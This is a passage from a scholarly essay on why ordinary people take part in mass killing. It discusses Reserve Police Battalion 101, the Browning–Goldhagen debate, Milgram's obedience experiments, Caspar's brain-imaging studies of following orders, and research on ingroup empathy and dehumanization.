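About a month later, one company of the battalion went to Łomazy, in eastern Poland, to help kill some 1,700 Jews. The commanders had seen how the men reacted to Józefów, so this time they divided the work. The policemen were to round up the victims and take them to the forest. The Hiwis, auxiliaries whom the SS had recruited from prisoner-of-war camps and trained, were to shoot them. But the Hiwis drank before and during the massacre until they were firing wildly, and the policemen had to take over while the Hiwis sobered up.

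| | Józefów | Łomazy |
|---|---|---|
| Main shooters | Policemen | Hiwis, with policemen taking over for a time |
| Contact beforehand | Each policeman walked beside his victim | Other policemen forced the victims into the grave in groups |
| Policemen's range | Point-blank | About 27 metres |
| Length of a turn | No clear end before nightfall | Five or six victims in about half an hour, then a rest |
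| Chance to withdraw | Trapp offered it openly | Nobody offered it |
| Policemen who quit after starting | Many, most of them early | None |

Under interrogation, the men described Łomazy without the horror they expressed about Józefów. Habituation is the obvious explanation, but there are others.

The men who could not bear to shoot had mostly dropped out already. Browning found that officers generally left them alone and kept them off later killing operations. Suppose 15 of 100 men quit at the first massacre and the officers send only the other 85 to the second. If nobody quits the second time, the quitting rate falls from 15 per cent to zero, even if killing has become no easier for any of the 85.

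The shorter turns may also have kept men shooting who felt as bad as before. Navarick describes a man's choice with a formula:

value of quitting = relief now − (relief at the end ÷ delay + value of finishing)

The formula divides the value of relief by the delay because distant relief counts for less than immediate relief. Suppose immediate relief is worth 10 to a policeman, finishing the job is worth 3, and the delay is measured in half-hours. At the start of an eight-hour massacre, relief at the end is worth only 10 ÷ 16, or about 0.6. The net value of quitting is therefore 10 − 0.6 − 3, or about 6.4, and he asks to leave. If he can rest after half an hour, the net value of quitting is 10 − 10 − 3, or −3, and he stays. His distress is the same in both cases, so in the terms used earlier, his commanders have made his feeling easier to overrule without dulling it.

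Navarick acknowledges that nobody can tell which of the changes at Łomazy mattered, because the commanders made them all at once. The men who had quit at Józefów had also faced intense pressure from their comrades since then, and this alone might explain why nobody quit at Łomazy.

The battalion's later work helps separate the effects of distance and repetition. For much of the autumn the policemen surrounded ghettos while Hiwis drove the inhabitants onto trains to the Treblinka extermination camp. The policemen recalled this with detachment, often saying "I was only in the police cordon there." Distance explains this attitude well, but the men also went on frequent patrols, which they called "Jew hunts", to find people hiding in the forests and shoot them on the spot. If distance alone had dulled their feelings, these killings should have brought the revulsion back. Instead, Browning found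 that nothing after Józefów seemed as terrible to the men who had shot all day there, and in time many of them volunteered.

Repetition probably did not remove the feeling entirely, since most of the men seem to have needed vodka to cope. One policeman who didn't drink said that most of the others drank so much because of the shootings, and that such a life was intolerable when sober.

Laboratory evidence also suggests that feelings do not fade just because someone keeps obeying. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram ordered volunteers to give a protesting man what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. Navarick reports a virtual-reality version by Slater and colleagues (2006), who measured volunteers' heart rates and sweating. Those who could see and hear the victim showed more stress than those who could not, and the gap in sweating widened as the session went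 on. But the victim's reactions also became more severe, and a single session is much shorter than a season of killing.

### Whether the men had anything to overcome

The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen studied the same interrogations and concluded that the men killed because they believed it was right. In *Reconceiving Central Aspects of the Holocaust* and later chapters of *Hitler's Willing Executioners*, Goldhagen (1996) agrees with Browning that these were ordinary Germans. By his count, 179 of the 550 members belonged to the Nazi Party and only 21 to the SS. He thinks their ordinariness makes the case worse, because in his view ordinary Germans had long believed that their country had to get rid of the Jews.

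Goldhagen points out that the men had repeated chances to withdraw. Before the shooting at Józefów, one sergeant told his platoon that nobody had to take part. None of them accepted the offer, although they had already helped to clear the ghetto. One policeman recalled comrades laughing because fragments of a murdered child had stuck to his sidearm. Goldhagen accepts that many of the men felt sick that day, but he attributes this to shock and gore, noting that soldiers often vomit and lose their appetites after their first battle. The battalion's medical orderly knew of nobody who had suffered a breakdown over the killing.

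Goldhagen and Browning debated the question in Washington in April 1996, and *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996) contains their speeches. Goldhagen quoted a member of the battalion who said that so many men volunteered for firing squads that some had to stay behind. He also described a death march from a camp at Helmbrechts near the end of the war. One of Himmler's adjutants had ordered the guards to treat the prisoners well, yet over the next three weeks they killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women and none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women. Obedience cannot explain these killings, which violated the adjutant's order.

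If Goldhagen is right, the policemen had to get used to blood and noise, but they had no pity to overcome because they had never pitied Jews. Their values would not have changed at Józefów, so the battalion would be poor evidence against the fixing claim, which predicts that people who endorse a killing lack the usual revulsion at it.

Browning objected mainly to how Goldhagen chose his evidence. Goldhagen threw out any testimony that made a perpetrator look better unless something else confirmed it. He had good reason to distrust such statements, since defendants lie. But because he kept the admissions of hatred and excluded most accounts of reluctance, he was bound to conclude that the men of the battalion were enthusiastic killers.

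A witness with no motive to excuse Germans described a more mixed group. Oswald Rufeisen, a Jewish teenager who hid his identity, spent eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in what is now Belarus. Its 13 policemen were also reservists. In *Revisiting the Holocaust Perpetrators*, Browning (2011) reports that, according to Rufeisen, four of them killed without remorse, five carried out orders passively, and four did not take part in killing Jews, and nobody bothered them for staying away. Rufeisen thought that the others regarded killing Jews as dirty work, unlike fighting partisans. Thirteen men are too few to establish a rate, but his account makes it hard to believe that all such policemen thought alike.

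Browning's other comparisons are weaker. Fourteen young men from Luxembourg served in the battalion, and they had not grown up in the culture that Goldhagen blames. One German witness said they were present at every action of their company after Józefów. Two of the Luxembourgers later published memoirs that list their acts of defiance in detail and never mention Jews. Browning infers that they killed like everyone else, since they would otherwise have boasted of refusing. This is plausible, but it relies on one witness and on what the memoirs leave out.

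He also described how some of the policemen, on their way to the cinema in January 1943, heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They went to the village of Niezdów and killed 12 to 15 elderly Poles, even though they learned partway through that the policeman was only wounded, and then went back to the cinema. By then they could kill people who were not Jewish, but they had already been killing Jews for six months, so the episode is weak evidence of what they could have done when they left Hamburg.

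Goldhagen also argued that if most of the men had disapproved of the killing, peer pressure would have pushed the others to refuse. Browning answered in his 2011 lecture that each man may have wrongly assumed that the rest approved. Psychologists have found the same mistake among gang members, many of whom privately dislike the crimes they commit together.

### A salesman's letters home

The best evidence that killing changed people's attitudes comes from letters that a policeman wrote at the time. He was a 40-year-old former salesman from Bremen who served as a company photographer in a different unit, Reserve Police Battalion 105. Browning traces what he told his wife during the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941.

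At first he made fun of his officers for taking themselves so seriously. In early July he wrote that anybody could seize Jews off the street as servants. But he also gave them bread, because "I cannot be so tough". A month later he reported that 150 Jewish men, women and children had been shot where he was staying. He told his wife that it had to be, and asked her not to mention it to their eldest daughter yet.

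By the end of the summer he was calling Russians beasts and trash. He missed one execution and remarked that people said it had been fun. After filming another, he wrote that the film would greatly interest their children.

Within a few months, this man went from hiding the killings from his daughter to wanting to show them to her. What people want for their own children is a good indication of what they endorse, and he had no judge to impress. But a man writing home from a war may play down his doubts, and one man's letters can't show how common such a change was. He was also living among killers in a brutal campaign, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from repeated exposure to killing.

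Browning explains such changes with *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their conduct contradicts their standards. A man who has shot people can't undo it, but he can relieve the discomfort by deciding that they deserved to die. His new belief then makes the next killing easier. On this account, killing can produce conviction as well as result from it, so a policeman who hated Jews in 1943 may not have hated them in the same way a year earlier.

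If this is right, the battalion is a counterexample to the fixing claim. The men began with feelings and values that opposed the killing, but some came to endorse it. The cost claim fits the evidence better, since the men were distressed and many needed alcohol, but it also predicts that most of them would return to their old values when the pressure ended. One shooter said it only occurred to him years later that the killing was wrong. His old standards may have returned, or he may have absorbed those of postwar Germany.

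### Fighters who came to enjoy violence

Some fighters not only get used to violence but begin to look forward to it. The psychologist Thomas Elbert and his colleagues call this *appetitive aggression*, in which a person finds hurting others exciting or pleasurable. They distinguish it from *reactive aggression*, in which a person lashes out at a threat. *Treating Traumatized Offenders and Veterans by Means of Narrative Exposure Therapy* quotes a football hooligan who compared violence to heroin, and an American Vietnam veteran who compared a "combat high" to an injection of morphine.

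Most of the research comes from wars in central and eastern Africa. For *Combat high or traumatic stress*, Köbach, Schaal and Elbert (2015) interviewed 213 former members of armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Those who had committed more violence reported more appetitive aggression, but not necessarily more symptoms of trauma. For *Violent Offending Promotes Appetitive Aggression Rather than Posttraumatic Stress*, Köbach, Nandi and colleagues (2015) repeated the study with a larger group of demobilized soldiers in Burundi, using a statistical method that ranks many possible predictors at once. The number of violent acts a soldier had committed best predicted his appetitive aggression, and the number of traumatic events he had experienced best predicted his trauma symptoms.

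The link also holds among people who never joined an armed group. *When combat prevents PTSD symptoms* compares former child soldiers in northern Uganda with people whom the rebels had not abducted. The former child soldiers enjoyed violence more, but in both groups only the number of crimes a person had committed significantly predicted how much they enjoyed it.

These findings fit the learning rule described earlier. If a fighter expects an attack to be horrible but feels a rush of excitement, his estimate of how rewarding violence is will rise. But the researchers questioned people only once, after the fighting, and the same correlation would appear if people who already enjoyed violence committed more of it. Being a victim of violence may also make violence more appealing. *Perpetuating the cycle of violence in South African low-income communities* reports that young men who had been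 victims of violence were more attracted to it, and that this attraction predicted how much violence they committed. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure people's enjoyment of violence before and after their first attack.

People can also enjoy violence without endorsing it. The hooligan who compared it to heroin complained that men like him were sent to prison when they should have gone to a rehabilitation clinic. He seems to have thought his enjoyment needed treatment, much like an addict who disowns a craving. His case suggests that violence can become rewarding to a person while at least some of their values stay the same.

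### Trauma without remorse

Killers who seem hardened may still suffer later. The psychologist Rachel MacNair coined the term *perpetration-induced traumatic stress* for trauma that results from a person's own violence. Its symptoms are those of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), such as nightmares, flashbacks and avoiding reminders. If these symptoms are common among killers, their old feelings may have survived underneath.

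The largest surveys of such people come from Rwanda, where the 1994 genocide killed at least 800,000 people. *Recovery After Genocide* (Barnes-Ceeney, Gideon and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 180 men and 122 women serving sentences for genocide in three prisons. Officials confirmed that all of them had killed. More than 20 years after the genocide, their average score on a standard PTSD checklist was 40.5 out of 85. Two-thirds scored above 35, the upper end of the range that usually suggests PTSD in civilians, and 23 per cent scored above 50.

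A high checklist score doesn't establish that someone has PTSD, however. Barnes-Ceeney and colleagues cite a study by Schaal and colleagues in which only 13.5 per cent of 269 perpetrators met the diagnostic criteria. Other researchers estimated almost the same rate, 13.6 per cent, in a random sample of 913 Rwandans. Estimates for the general population vary widely, and *Rates and predictors of mental stress in Rwanda* cites community surveys with rates of 24.8 and 46.4 per cent. From these figures, it isn't clear that having killed made PTSD more likely than living through the genocide did.

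The prisoners' symptoms could also have other causes. Barnes-Ceeney and colleagues did not ask what each prisoner had done, and their questions referred to "the genocide" in general. A woman who killed a neighbour might have nightmares about the killing, about the death of her own brother, or about fleeing the country. Many of the prisoners had also spent well over a decade in prison.

A study of 204 fighters in eastern Congo comes closer to isolating the effect of a person's own violence. As *Disarming Ex-Combatants’ Minds* summarizes it, those who had committed more violence had more PTSD symptoms if an armed group had forced them to join, but not if they had volunteered. The volunteers had committed more violent acts and enjoyed violence more. These results fit the idea that killing is most traumatic for people who never accepted it, but armed groups may also have treated forced recruits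 more brutally when they made them kill. *Aggression inoculates against PTSD symptom severity* cites two other studies, of Ugandan child soldiers and Rwandan perpetrators, in which those who enjoyed violence more had less severe symptoms. Enjoying violence may protect people from trauma, but it is also possible that trauma makes violence less enjoyable.

Even nightmares caused by a person's own killing don't show that their values held. A man can dream about an exploding skull because the sight terrified him and still believe that the victim had to die. Soldiers who are proud of their war have flashbacks too. The policeman who fired at the ceiling had his nightmare within hours of the Józefów massacre, and his battalion went on killing for more than a year.

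*Moral injury* is a closer match for what we want to know. Clinicians use the term for lasting guilt, shame or loss of trust after someone does, or fails to prevent, something that violates their own moral beliefs. A person can have it without the fear typical of PTSD, and may have acquired the beliefs in question only after the act. A killer who rejects his movement ten years later can feel intense guilt about things that didn't trouble him at the time.

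*Remorse* goes further, because a remorseful person judges the act wrong and wants to make up for it. Barnes-Ceeney and colleagues did not measure remorse, but many of the 75 prisoners they interviewed said they had apologized to their victims' families. One woman said that if her victim's widow had no child, she could help the widow by giving her one of her own children. But the prisoners had attended government programmes on unity and reconciliation, and many would soon have to live among the families they had harmed, so they had strong reasons to apologize whatever they believed.

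In November 1964, one member of Battalion 101 told investigators that he remembered only a few minor deportations. Two days later he came back without a summons, saying he wanted to unburden his conscience, and described the shootings in the forest at Józefów. He was the man who had run away and vomited, and he now said that he had missed his fourth victim on purpose. By then 22 years had passed and his country had long since condemned the killings, so we cannot tell even from this confession whether he had thought them wrong when he shot his first three victims.

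## What orders do to the response to another person's pain

A policeman's account, twenty years later, of how he felt at Józefów depends on his memory and his honesty. In a laboratory, psychologists can order a participant to hurt another person and record how the participant reacts while deciding what to do. But they have to fake the harm or keep it mild, so their results may not carry over to killing.

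### Milgram's experiments

In 1961 and 1962, Stanley Milgram recruited volunteers for what he called a study of memory at Yale University. Each volunteer was a "teacher" and met a "learner", who seemed to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram. Whenever the learner made a mistake, the teacher had to press a switch that supposedly gave him an electric shock. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. The learner received no shocks, but in most versions he cried out, demanded to be released and eventually fell silent. If the teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter urged him to continue, and ended the session if four such prompts in a row failed.

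Milgram ran more than 20 versions, usually with 40 people in each, and counted how many pressed the last switch.

| Version | Went to 450 volts (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, pounds on the wall | 65 |
| Teacher also hears his complaints | 63 |
| Learner in the same room | 40 |
| Teacher has to hold the learner's hand on a shock plate | 30 |
| Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | About 21 |
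| Shabby office building with no link to Yale | 48 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 10 |
| Someone else presses the switches while the volunteer assists | 93 |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 3 |

Obedience fell by more than half as the learner was brought closer, as we would expect if distress at his suffering held people back. But distress may not have been the only cause, since a teacher in the same room also had to face the learner's reproaches. The experimenter's presence mattered at least as much. When he gave his orders by telephone, some teachers told him they were raising the voltage while they pressed the lowest switch. When teachers could choose the voltage themselves, only one in 40 chose the highest, so very few of them can have wanted to hurt the learner badly.

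Many of those who obeyed were visibly upset. In his first report, in 1963, Milgram described volunteers who sweated, trembled, stuttered, groaned and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen of the 40 laughed nervously, and three had uncontrollable seizures. A businessman who had arrived smiling and confident was close to nervous collapse within 20 minutes, yet he obeyed to the end. These people overruled a feeling that was still strong, though the orders may also have dulled it in a way an observer couldn't detect.

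Researchers have since repeated parts of the experiment. Jerry Burger, an American psychologist, stopped his version at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be let out. He reported in 2009 that 70 per cent of his volunteers were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's equivalent version. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and his colleagues found in 2017 that 72 of 80 people pressed all ten switches on a shorter panel. Both teams stopped early for ethical reasons, so they confirmed that most people will obey the first orders but not that most will continue to the highest voltage.

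A more serious doubt is whether Milgram's volunteers believed the shocks were real. When he asked them afterwards, 56 per cent said they had fully believed it, and 24 per cent said they had some doubts but thought the learner was probably getting shocks. The psychologist Gina Perry studied the recordings and papers in Yale's archive and found that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed people much harder than Milgram had reported. She also found an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, in which people who fully believed the shocks were real tended to stop earlier than people who didn't.

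The overall obedience rate could be much higher than the rate among volunteers who believed they were hurting someone. Suppose that 56 of 100 volunteers are convinced and 28 of them obey to the end, while 37 of the 44 doubters do. The overall rate is 65 per cent, but the rate among the convinced is only 50 per cent. But the volunteers reported their beliefs after the session, when anyone who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to say that he never really believed the shocks were real.

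### Handing over responsibility or sharing a cause

Milgram thought that a person under authority shifts into an *agentic state*. Caspar and Pech (2024) explain in *Obedience to authority reduces cognitive conflict before an action* that people in this state see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel personally responsible. Caspar and Pech add that, according to critics, nobody had tested the idea in a systematic, well-controlled way.

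The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have a different explanation, *engaged followership*, in which the obedient volunteers identified with the experimenter and believed they were helping an important scientific project. Part of their evidence comes from the experimenter's four prompts. The last one, "You have no other choice, you must go on", is the most like an order, and everybody who heard it in Burger's replication refused. Telling people that the experiment required them to continue worked much better. But people heard the last prompt only if they had already resisted the other three, so they were the most reluctant to begin with. Haslam and Reicher therefore gave different prompts to different people in an online task, which was to choose negative words to describe increasingly pleasant groups. Appeals to science again worked best. Caspar and Pech object that this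 kind of evidence comes from passive or virtual behaviour, and that researchers who used real behaviour found no reliable support for the theory.

Even so, some of Caspar's own volunteers sound like engaged followers. In the pilot study for *When the brain says “No!”* (Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar, 2024), which took place in a hospital scanner, nobody refused an order, and the volunteers later said they had not dared to disobey in a hospital. In the main study, those who never refused said they were just following orders so as to conduct the experiment correctly. They gave both the orders and the purpose as reasons, so their answer fits both theories.

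If Milgram was right, an obedient person still holds his old values but no longer acts on them. If Haslam and Reicher are right, he is acting on something he endorses, the progress of science, and ranks it above the learner's suffering. He would then resemble a parent who holds a screaming toddler still for a vaccination, except that he has misjudged what the suffering is for.

### Shocks given freely and under orders

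Milgram inferred his volunteers' feelings from their faces and talk. Emilie Caspar, a neuroscientist at Ghent University, wanted to know whether orders weaken what people feel when someone else is in pain. In her basic experiment, two strangers take turns as "agent" and "victim". The agent can give the victim real, mildly painful shocks, which both people have tried before the task starts. The agent sits in another room and sees the victim's hand twitch on live video.

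For *Obeying orders reduces vicarious brain activation towards victims' pain* (2020), Caspar and her colleagues scanned the agents' brains. According to Young's *When we follow orders to hurt someone, we feel their pain less* (2020), the 40 participants were mostly women and averaged about 25 years old. In 60 trials the agent heard "you can decide". In another 60, the experimenter ordered a shock half the time and forbade one the other half. The agent earned five euro cents for each shock.

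The researchers measured the *vicarious pain response*, brain activity on seeing another person in pain that resembles the response to one's own pain. It was weaker when agents gave a shock under orders than when they chose to give it. The reduction covered several regions, including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which are also active when people are in pain themselves. A pattern of activity that researchers associate with guilt was weaker too. Agents said they felt less responsible, less bad and less sorry when following orders. They also rated the ordered shocks as less painful, though they knew the strength never changed.

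Agents gave an average of 23 shocks when they were free to choose and 30 under orders. This difference is weak evidence that orders made people more willing to hurt, because the experimenter had decided on 30. If she had ordered ten shocks, obedient agents would have given fewer under orders than they did freely. The University of Amsterdam nevertheless presents the difference as a finding about coercion. The 23 free shocks are more surprising, because people chose to hurt a stranger for five cents in more than a third of the trials. In *Why nobody feels responsible for a war crime*, an article from the European Commission's research news service CORDIS, Caspar says she had been sure that nobody would give shocks freely.

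Caspar and Pech repeated the comparison with 59 people and found no clear difference in the number of shocks. Their participants rated their feelings afterwards on a scale from −3 (not at all) to 3 (strongly).

| How they felt | When free | Under orders |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | 2.19 | −0.14 |
| Sorry | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| Bad | 0.38 | −0.31 |

Participants handed over much of their responsibility, as Milgram would have predicted. Relative to how much people varied, the drop in felt responsibility was more than three times as large as the drop in feeling sorry or bad. None of these ratings came close to −3, so the average participant did not entirely disown the shocks.

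Caspar and Pech also recorded a brain rhythm that grows stronger when a decision pulls someone in two directions. It was weaker before people obeyed an order than before they made a free choice, which suggests that obeying involved less inner conflict. But the drop was similar whether the order was to give a shock or to withhold one, so it may only mean that following instructions takes less effort than deciding for oneself. Participants in these experiments do say that following orders is easier. A more informative finding is that people with more conflict gave fewer shocks when they chose freely, but the strength of the conflict had no clear relation to the number of shocks given under orders.

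All these averages leave out people who hardly ever give a shock, because a researcher can't measure how their brains respond to giving one. Caspar and Pech dropped 23 of their 59 participants from the brain analysis because they had too few trials of at least one kind. Those dropped included anyone who never gave a shock when free to choose, and these may be the people whose response to another person's pain weakens least under orders.

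People who obey orders also still respond to the victim's pain, though orders seem to weaken the response. In a study by Tricoche and colleagues, participants rated the victim's pain at 587 out of 1,000 on average when they obeyed an order to shock, compared with 114 when they obeyed an order not to. The insula and many other brain regions were more active when participants saw a shock than when they did not. In *Psychopathic traits mediate guilt-related anterior midcingulate activity under authority pressure*, volunteers doing a virtual task took longer to follow harmful orders than neutral ones.

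This kind of dulling is also temporary. Caspar's participants moved between free and ordered blocks in a single session, and their responses changed with the instructions, whereas people's values don't change back and forth within an hour. The effect is therefore unlike the habituation in Battalion 101, where killing became easier over months. It might still make such habituation more likely, if someone who feels less at the first killing is more willing to kill again, but one session of mild shocks cannot test that.

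Giving orders has a similar effect to receiving them. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), the participant in the scanner told a second person whether to press the button. Sometimes participants made the decision themselves, as commanders, and sometimes they passed on the experimenter's order. Their response to the victim's pain was equally low in both roles, and lower than in the people who had pressed the button themselves in the 2020 study. The researchers had expected a stronger response from commanders because commanders had more power.

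The commanders were free to choose, but their response did not stay high. It seems that people also need to carry out the act themselves to respond fully to the pain it causes. In a chain of command, one person decides and another presses the button, so nobody may have the full response. However, the comparison involves two separate groups of people, and only 23 of the 40 recruits provided usable scans, partly because 12 recruits gave too few shocks.

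### Who refuses

According to CORDIS, Caspar has said that only 16 of about 800 people she tested refused to follow orders. But refusal depends heavily on the set-up. In most of those experiments, nobody mentioned that participants could refuse. Caspar later designed a version in which the experimenter doesn't insist and participants know they will be paid whatever they do. Belgian students refused between 7 and 61 per cent of orders to shock in this version, depending on the variant.

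Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama (2022), in *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context*, used this version to test 144 young people of Rwandan descent born after the 1994 genocide, 72 in Rwanda and 72 in Belgium. The experimenter ordered 64 shocks and forbade 32. Participants in Belgium refused 36.26 per cent of the orders to shock, compared with 3.66 per cent in Rwanda, where 62 of the 72 never refused. Neither earning money for the shocks nor being told outright that they were free to refuse made a clear difference.

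At the end of the session, the participants watched a computer give the victim 14 more shocks while electrodes on their scalps recorded their responses. People with a stronger response to these shocks had refused more orders. A response one standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically vary) above average went with a refusal rate about 0.45 standard deviations higher. People who said they had felt more responsible also refused more often, as did those who showed more conflict before giving a shock.

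When the researchers analyzed all their measures together, the weight of the pain response fell from 0.45 to 0.16. Felt responsibility had a weight of 0.32 and conflict had 0.31, while willingness to submit to authority counted against refusal, at −0.22. The pain response may act partly by increasing conflict, because a person who feels the victim's pain has more reason to feel torn. But the response to pain was not the main thing that separated those who refused from those who obeyed.

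It doesn't explain the gap between the countries either. The two groups differed tenfold in how often they refused, yet they showed no conclusive overall difference in their brain responses to pain or in how responsible they felt. They did differ in their attitudes to authority and in how much conflict they showed. The experimenter was a white woman, chosen so that participants in Rwanda would not link her with their government, and they may have been especially deferential to a foreign scientist. Caspar and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about the genocide from mild shocks given by students.

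A weaker response to pain could be a result of obeying rather than a cause of it. By the time the computer took over, an obedient participant had watched the victim receive 64 shocks, while someone who always refused had seen almost none. The obedient may have responded less because they had got used to it. Their ratings of responsibility could also be a result of obeying, since people who gave many shocks had a motive to play down their part. And because the researchers measured brain responses when nobody was obeying orders, the results show how strongly a person responds to pain in general, but not whether orders dull that response less in people who refuse.

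Tricoche and colleagues addressed that question more directly by scanning 56 people while they obeyed or refused orders. After the failed pilot, they told participants that they did not have to follow instructions. About a quarter refused more than 90 per cent of the orders to shock, and about 30 per cent refused fewer than 10 per cent. Five people gave shocks most of the time even when the experimenter told them not to. Participants who did this tended to say they were bored or wanted the money.

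People refused more often overall if, when they obeyed, their brain activity differed more between giving a shock and withholding one. This link was clearest in regions involved in working out what other people think and feel, and was too weak to be reliable in the insula, which is more closely associated with sharing pain. How often people refused was not linked to how painful they thought the shocks were, or to how bad, sorry or responsible they said they felt. People who refused more often were more likely to say they had disobeyed for moral reasons.

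The researchers expected that a strong response to one shock would lead a person to refuse the next order. They found no sign of this, but they had few suitable trials to test it on. Most participants behaved consistently throughout, which looks more like applying a decision they had already made than gradually moving towards refusal because of their feelings. Someone who has resolved not to hurt others may also find giving a shock more jarring, in which case the value would be strengthening the feeling.

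Only an experiment that changes the response can show which comes first. Tricoche and colleagues describe one in which researchers used a weak electric current to reduce activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a region that helps people understand others' states of mind. Participants were then quicker to follow orders to harm a virtual character. This is evidence of cause and effect, but it concerns how quickly people obeyed, not whether they refused, and the region is not specific to pain.

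Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, ran the same test on 53 officer cadets from Belgium's Royal Military Academy and compared them with the earlier civilians. The cadets refused less often, and only six refused more than 90 per cent of the orders, while 14 civilians did. No cadet repeatedly gave shocks against orders. Similar brain regions were active in both groups.

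Among the cadets, but not the civilians, those who refused more often also reported feeling worse and sorrier about giving shocks (correlations of 0.47 to 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match). Tricoche and colleagues suggest that moral principle was enough to make civilians disobey, whereas cadets, who are used to obeying, also needed a strong emotion. Feeling would then have an important role where the habit of obedience is strongest. But the cadets rated their feelings after the task, when those who had refused may have wanted to explain why. They also had a different reason to obey. Cadets are not allowed to earn money on duty, so their five cents went to a charity of their choice, and a cadet who gave a shock was slightly hurting one person to help others.

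## Loyalty to a group against empathy, pain and fear of death

The volunteers in Caspar's experiments hurt strangers they had nothing against. Outside the laboratory, people who take part in mass killing usually do it for a nation, a party or some other group, and often believe that the victims threaten it. Loyalty to a group is itself a feeling, often a strong one, so an ideology can change what people do by redirecting their affection and pity towards the group, and their fear and anger towards its supposed enemies.

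### Empathy for rivals

People tend to respond less to pain in members of other groups. *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias* describes an early brain-imaging experiment in which Chinese and Caucasian participants watched clips of a needle pricking someone's face or a cotton swab touching it. The needle produced a stronger vicarious pain response in the anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex when the face belonged to someone from the viewer's own group. Activity in the cingulate did not increase when the face belonged to someone from the other group.

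In 2010 Grit Hein and colleagues had football fans watch another man receive painful shocks. Each fan could then help the man by taking on some of the pain himself. According to *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy*, the left anterior insula was more active when the victim supported the fan's own team, and fans with more of this activity were more willing to share his pain. When the victim supported a rival team, the ventral striatum, an area that responds to rewards, was more active. Fans with more of this activity were less likely to help the rival, as were fans who thought badly of him.

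Some of the fans felt enough empathy to accept pain, but they felt it mainly for their own side. It is less certain that they enjoyed watching a rival suffer, because the striatum does not respond only to pleasure. The insula also does not always show the clearest difference between responses to one's own group and to outsiders. *The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition* pools many brain-imaging studies, and in its analysis of empathy the advantage for one's own group peaked in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which helps people think about other minds. The difference may lie less in how much of an outsider's pain people share than in how much they think about him.

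People can also feel less empathy for someone they believe is guilty. *Empathic Neural Responses Predict Group Allegiance* cites an experiment in which observers responded less to a person's pain if they believed he had played unfairly in a simple economic game. A movement may therefore weaken people's pity by convincing them that its victims are guilty, even if they never doubt that the victims are human.

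Empathy for one's own group can make people more willing to harm outsiders. In 2017, Emile Bruneau, Mina Cikara and Rebecca Saxe reported surveys that asked Americans about Arabs, Hungarians about refugees and Greeks about Germans. People who empathized more with the other group were less willing to see it harmed, while those who empathized more with their own group were more willing. Himmler appealed to this kind of empathy with his example of the anti-tank ditch.

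### Whether killers see their victims as less than human

Many scholars explain atrocities by *dehumanization*. In its strongest form, this means that killers see their victims as less than human and so feel no pity for them. Such a killer might care about human beings as much as before, but not count his victims among them.

In *Why are people violent?*, Fiske and Rai (2014) argue that most violence is morally motivated. They condemn most of it, but they think attackers usually feel, as they act, that the victim ought to suffer or die. On this view, the attackers' moral language is more than a later excuse. Himmler's claim to "the moral right" to kill the Jews is the sort of statement Fiske and Rai would expect.

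Over (2019), in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, doubts that killers commonly see their victims as subhuman. She points out that a 1939 Nazi pamphlet described Jews as weeds, parasites and worms, but also as swindlers, thieves and deceivers, which are terms for people. Killers also humiliate their victims and make them watch one another die, which people don't do to rats. Over notes that people cherish babies and pets, even though they think both lack many human qualities. She suggests that propagandists use animal names because a single word can convey that a group is disgusting, dangerous and low in status.

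Defenders of the theory think Over has misrepresented it. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, call her target a straw man and say she ignores much of the evidence. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, agree that she mainly attacks an exaggerated version but welcome her questions.

The two sides disagree about whether the killer has to overcome pity. On one view, he has none to overcome because the victim seems subhuman to him. On the other, the victim seems human and guilty, so the killer may have to overcome some pity, but anger and a sense of duty help him do so. He may even want the victim to understand why he is being made to suffer.

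Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, tested this in five online experiments with Americans. They distinguished *instrumental violence*, harm done to gain something else, from *moral violence*, harm the attacker thinks the victim deserves. They measured dehumanization by asking how capable the victim was of planning, feeling pain, loving and hating.

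The first two experiments used real practices as cases. The instrumental ones were sweatshops, animal experiments and drone strikes that kill Iraqi civilians, and the moral ones were executing murderers, killing enemy soldiers and drone strikes that kill terrorists. In the third experiment, participants imagined breaking a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some participants read only that he was a man, while others read that he was a 29-year-old called John who was "ambitious and imaginative, but also high-strung and insecure". In the last two experiments, some participants imagined pricking a stranger's finger, either for $10 or because he was evil, and everyone rated how much of a mind he had.

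| | Harm for gain | Harm as punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between seeing less humanity and approving of the practice | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| The same correlation for drone strikes | 0.34 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to break the thumb of "a man", and of John (1 to 7) | 4.64, 3.90 | 4.04, 4.13 |
| Humanity of a stranger they imagined hurting, and of one they did not (1 to 5) | 3.91, 4.46 | 3.98, 3.78 |
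| The same ratings when the stranger was asleep | 2.99, 2.85 | 3.60, 2.98 |

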